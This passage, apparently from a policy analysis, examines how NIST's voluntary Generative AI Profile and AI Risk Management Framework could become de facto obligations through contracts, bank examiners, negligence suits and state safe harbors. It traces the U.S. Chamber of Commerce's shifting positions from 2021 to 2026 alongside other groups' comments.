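Nothing comparable connects the final profile to the Chamber's letter. The requests that NIST met, such as flexibility and consistency with the AI RMF, are ones many organizations would make and NIST probably favored already. NIST met the Chamber's more distinctive requests, on vendors' red-teaming and sector rules, only in part or not at all.

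In describing how the profile was developed, NIST gives more weight to its Generative AI Public Working Group than to any one letter. It says the group focused on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and that the suggested actions mainly address those four topics. This helps explain why so many provenance actions remained despite SIIA's criticism. The group was open to the public, so companies could also contribute without writing a formal letter.

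NIST does not explain in the final profile which comments it accepted or why it shortened the list. It says only that public comments and responses to several requests for information "informed" the work. It had little time to do more, since its editorial board approved the text on 25 July, less than eight weeks after comments closed. NIST attributes only one point to "some commenters." In a footnote about terminology, it reports their objection that the word "hallucination," which the Chamber used throughout its discussion of the problem, makes AI systems sound human.

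## Can voluntary guidance still burden a business?

Voluntary guidance can burden a business when someone other than its author decides to enforce it. A large customer, a bank examiner, a court or a state legislature could each impose costs on a business that ignores the Generative AI Profile. From 2021 to 2023, the Chamber promoted NIST's voluntary framework as a flexible way to manage AI risks. But in October 2025, Richards, writing for the Chamber, warned that state legislation increasingly cited the same framework as a "de facto regulatory baseline" (Richards, 2025).

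### Why the Chamber wanted a voluntary framework

The Chamber had called for an AI risk framework since 2020, and it supported the law directing NIST to write one. In its first comments on the project, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) argued that AI has too many uses for a single prescriptive framework, and that many of those uses carry little risk of harming anyone. It proposed a "risk triage," in which a company classifies a use as low-risk or high-risk before choosing safeguards. A furniture store might only spot-check a program that plans delivery routes, while a hospital would test a diagnostic tool thoroughly.

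The Chamber also argued that AI was changing faster than skills, regulations and professional credentials could keep up. It asked NIST not to set requirements for ideas such as "explainability" and "auditability" before researchers had worked out what they involved. It warned that revealing details of a model's training data and algorithm to explain its decisions could make the model easier to copy or attack. The pace of change is a good reason to revise guidance often, but a weaker reason to keep it voluntary, because regulators can revise their rules too, though usually more slowly.

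The third argument was precedent. In a letter to Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework the "gold standard" for data protection in the United States. But that precedent also supports the opposite worry, because a framework that works well is an obvious model for regulators. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) notes that NIST frameworks have served as a basis for state and federal regulations, such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity rule for financial firms.

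The Chamber seems to have anticipated that voluntary guidance could burden businesses. Commenting on the first draft of the AI RMF, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) asked for a disclaimer that the framework was "law and regulation agnostic." It also wanted NIST to say that companies could audit their own AI systems, so that nobody would read "auditing" as a call for outside auditors. But it didn't claim that voluntary guidance was always enough. In its 2023 letter, it quoted its own AI commission, which had recommended "soft law" such as the AI RMF for lower-risk uses, as a supplement to rules.

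### How guidance becomes an obligation

**Contracts.** The American Bankers Association (ABA) found the April draft of the profile too dense but praised it, predicting that it would become "a benchmark for maturing existing practices," according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA suggests further refinements to generative AI framework* (2024). A bank that measures itself against the profile can easily measure its suppliers against it too.

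Suppose a bank wants to buy a chatbot from a software firm with 20 employees. The bank's purchasing team copies several dozen of NIST's suggested actions into a questionnaire, and its lawyers turn some of the answers into contract terms. The firm must document its training data, test for confabulation every quarter and report incidents within a fixed time. If it fails, the bank can end the contract or sue. NIST required none of this, but the contract binds the firm, and the firm's next customer may send a different questionnaire.

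The government is also a customer. The Pentagon has often made compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress has directed the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys, and the firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance.

In February 2024 the American Bankers Association asked NIST to keep its generative AI guidance customizable and nonbinding. The association also noted that regulators already oversee how banks manage risk, ABA Banking Journal reported. An examiner reviewing a bank's chatbot needs something to compare it with, and a detailed government document is a convenient choice. The bank may then find it easier to follow the document than to explain why it didn't.

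Banks have experienced this with SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of the models they use to make decisions. Richards complained that this guidance "acts as de facto regulation" and leads to extensive documentation even for low-risk AI tools. In 2021 the Chamber had recommended SR 11-7 to NIST as a source of principles for the AI RMF. The two positions are compatible, since a company can like a set of principles and dislike how examiners apply them. But the change suggests that the burden depends at least as much on who checks compliance as on the text itself.

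SR 11-7 is only partly comparable to the profile, because bank regulators wrote SR 11-7 themselves and can act against a bank that manages its models badly. The profile would have a similar effect only if those regulators adopted it, formally or out of habit. They can also write their own AI guidance. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework with sixteen components, including testing, documentation and vendor risk. The OCC (2026) described its considerations as illustrative and told examiners to take a bank's size and complexity into account. A cautious bank will probably still prepare evidence on all sixteen components.

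A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. If a clinic's AI model left an allergy out of a patient's record, and the clinic had never tested the model under realistic conditions, the patient's lawyer could point out that NIST's profile suggests such testing. The court would not have to accept the profile as the standard of care, and the clinic could argue that its other precautions were adequate. A clinic that had followed the profile could use it in its defense.

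It is hard to say how much weight a court would give the profile. NIST removed the April draft's "minimum set" of actions from the final text, so a lawyer would have more trouble arguing that every careful company takes a particular step. The possibility of a lawsuit can still cost a company money, because its lawyers may advise it to review each action and record why it skipped any.

Texas and Colorado have passed AI laws that refer to NIST's framework. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and provides for civil penalties. When the governor signed it in June 2025, he told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules. Colorado's law, SB 205, covers uses of AI in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. Two members of Congress complained about it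 to the Secretary of Commerce in February 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026).

A legislature can require companies to follow a NIST document, or it can create a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects companies that have followed a named standard. A safe harbor is less strict, because a company that ignores the standard loses a legal defense but does not break the law.

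### What would a company have to show?

Safe harbor terms vary by statute, but a hypothetical shows the kind of work involved. Suppose a state bans certain harmful uses of AI and protects companies that follow the Generative AI Profile. A recruitment agency uses a chatbot to interview job applicants, and the attorney general accuses the agency of breaking the law.

The agency would first have to show that it followed the version of the profile that the statute covers. It would also need records from before the complaint, such as test results, meeting minutes and a log of problems it had found and fixed. These records would have to be about the interview chatbot, since a general company policy on AI does little to show whether anyone tested that system.

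Then the agency would have to show that it had done enough, which is harder when the profile sets no minimum. If it had skipped half of the suggested actions on bias, the attorney general could argue that it had not followed the profile, and NIST's text would not settle the dispute. The statute might help by requiring only "reasonable" or "substantial" compliance, but a judge would still have to decide what that meant.

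The flexibility that the Chamber asked for in February 2024 therefore suits a company that uses the profile as advice, but a company that wants legal protection would be better off with a short list of definite steps. The April draft's minimum set was far too long for that purpose.

Safe harbors can also be good for business, and the Chamber has asked for some itself. In his October 2025 letter, Richards proposed one for lower-risk models under the bank guidance, and another for lenders that use complex AI to decide who gets credit. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down, and some AI models can't produce reasons that people can easily interpret. Under the Chamber's proposal, a lender with suitable internal controls could use such a model. So the Chamber objects to only some of the ways in which governments give guidance legal weight.

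### Is there any evidence on cost?

The figures the Chamber has cited are for binding laws. Richards cited an estimate by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that SB 205 could cost Colorado up to 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in economic output. He also wrote that a California privacy rule would cost businesses half a billion dollars. A company has to obey those laws whatever they cost, but it can drop a NIST suggestion that seems too expensive, so the figures are of very little use for estimating the cost of the profile. Richards gave no estimate for the AI RMF.

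Some evidence suggests that companies use the framework. In February 2026, ten trade groups wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that companies had "invested heavily in implementing it," according to the Business Software Alliance's *Industry Groups* (2026). The groups had a reason to say this, since they were asking the government not to change the framework's core, and the announcement gave no figures on spending or on how many companies were involved. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show whether a small firm could afford the same investment.

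The Chamber's October 2025 letter also reported that nearly 60% of small businesses used generative AI. That figure doesn't show how many of them have read or followed a NIST document.

### The case for binding rules

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, answered NIST's request for information on 2 February 2024, the same day as the Chamber. In *CAP Comment Recommends Key Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2024), it called voluntary frameworks "not a sufficient substitute" for regulation and legislation. It argued that companies were releasing generative AI so quickly that the safety features that normally develop over time did not yet exist. It still supported NIST's work as a possible first step, because it saw little chance of AI legislation soon.

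The think tank wanted NIST to set out "requirements" for developers and those who deploy their models. It also wanted NIST to adopt categories from draft White House guidance for federal agencies, which presumed that certain uses of AI affect people's safety or rights. Under those categories, a company could not simply decide for itself that a hiring tool was low-risk.

A weakness of the Chamber's "risk triage" is that the company that sorts the risks also pays for the safeguards, while other people may suffer much of the harm. If a photo website generates a fake picture of a riot, it might lose a few customers, but people in the city shown could lose much more. Whether a company follows a voluntary guide depends on its conscience, its reputation and its fear of lawsuits, and these vary a good deal between companies.

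The Chamber wrote in a 2021 letter that some AI risks are impossible to identify or measure effectively, so a strict rule could demand something no company can do. In a 2024 letter, it argued that companies are already subject to laws on matters such as privacy and intellectual property, whether or not they use AI. It also argued that because many uses of AI are harmless, a broad rule would impose costs where there was little harm to prevent.

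These replies work well for the delivery program and less well for hiring or lending. The Chamber's commission had recommended soft law mainly for lower-risk uses, which leaves room for binding rules elsewhere. But when Colorado passed a law on higher-risk uses, the Chamber opposed it, partly because the law covers discriminatory results even when nobody intended them. Richards argued that discrimination claims about AI should require proof of intent, because he worried about penalizing companies for statistical differences with innocent causes. However, an applicant rejected by a biased model would find intent very hard to prove, since the company itself may not know about the bias.

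### From the order's revocation to late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the profile, but NIST did not withdraw the document. It had already finished the work, and companies had never needed the order to use the profile. The AI RMF has a firmer basis, because Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure, and in June it still listed the generative AI profile on its website beside the framework.

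The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says on the framework's web page that a revised version is in progress.

NIST's summary of that instruction mentions the AI RMF but not the profile. If NIST also applied the instruction to the profile, the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias would be most likely to change. A new framework could cause practical problems even if NIST did not change the profile. The profile's action codes use the framework's numbering, so they would no longer match if NIST renumbered the framework. A company relying on a safe harbor would also have to check which version its state's law referred to.

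President Trump's September 2026 order renaming AI "super intelligence" adds a smaller complication. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, NIST is updating its communications to use the new term, but existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

The Chamber still supported voluntary standards in 2025. It wrote to NIST that September and October about two "zero drafts," early texts that NIST hoped would lead to formal standards. On testing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked NIST to make red-teaming a central part of the standard instead of an optional appendix, and to add continuous monitoring, a scale for how severe problems are, and "requirements" for checking where models come from.

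In its October letter to NIST, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for less documentation, with "less prescriptive language" and the removal of several items, including a model's size and hyperparameters. It warned that detailed records of training data could breach licenses and expose companies to lawsuits. The profile also suggests documenting hyperparameters, though not publishing them, so the Chamber might have raised a similar objection if it had commented on the draft.

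Both letters fit the Chamber's earlier position fairly well. Guidance on testing helps a company find its own mistakes, while published documentation can help a competitor, an attacker or a plaintiff's lawyer. The Chamber's position changed more clearly later that October, when Richards wrote to the White House. He recommended revising the AI RMF to match the Action Plan and cited the framework's growing use in state legislation as a concern. He did not ask NIST to abandon the framework or make it mandatory. His main remedy was a federal approach that would override state AI laws, except in areas such as insurance that states have traditionally regulated.

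Other business groups put more emphasis on keeping NIST's existing AI risk management framework. Ten groups, including SIIA, TechNet and the ABA but not the Chamber, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in February 2026. They accepted that the department would make "targeted modifications" but asked it to keep the framework's structure and functions. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that they valued the framework as a "common language" that works across jurisdictions. In March, banking groups also asked for nonbinding guides on AI agents (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

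That same month the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the White House's proposal for a single national AI framework, which it hoped would prevent a "50-state patchwork." The Chamber did not mention NIST. Such a federal law could remove state penalties that worry the Chamber's members, but it might also remove any state safe harbors for companies that follow NIST's guidance.
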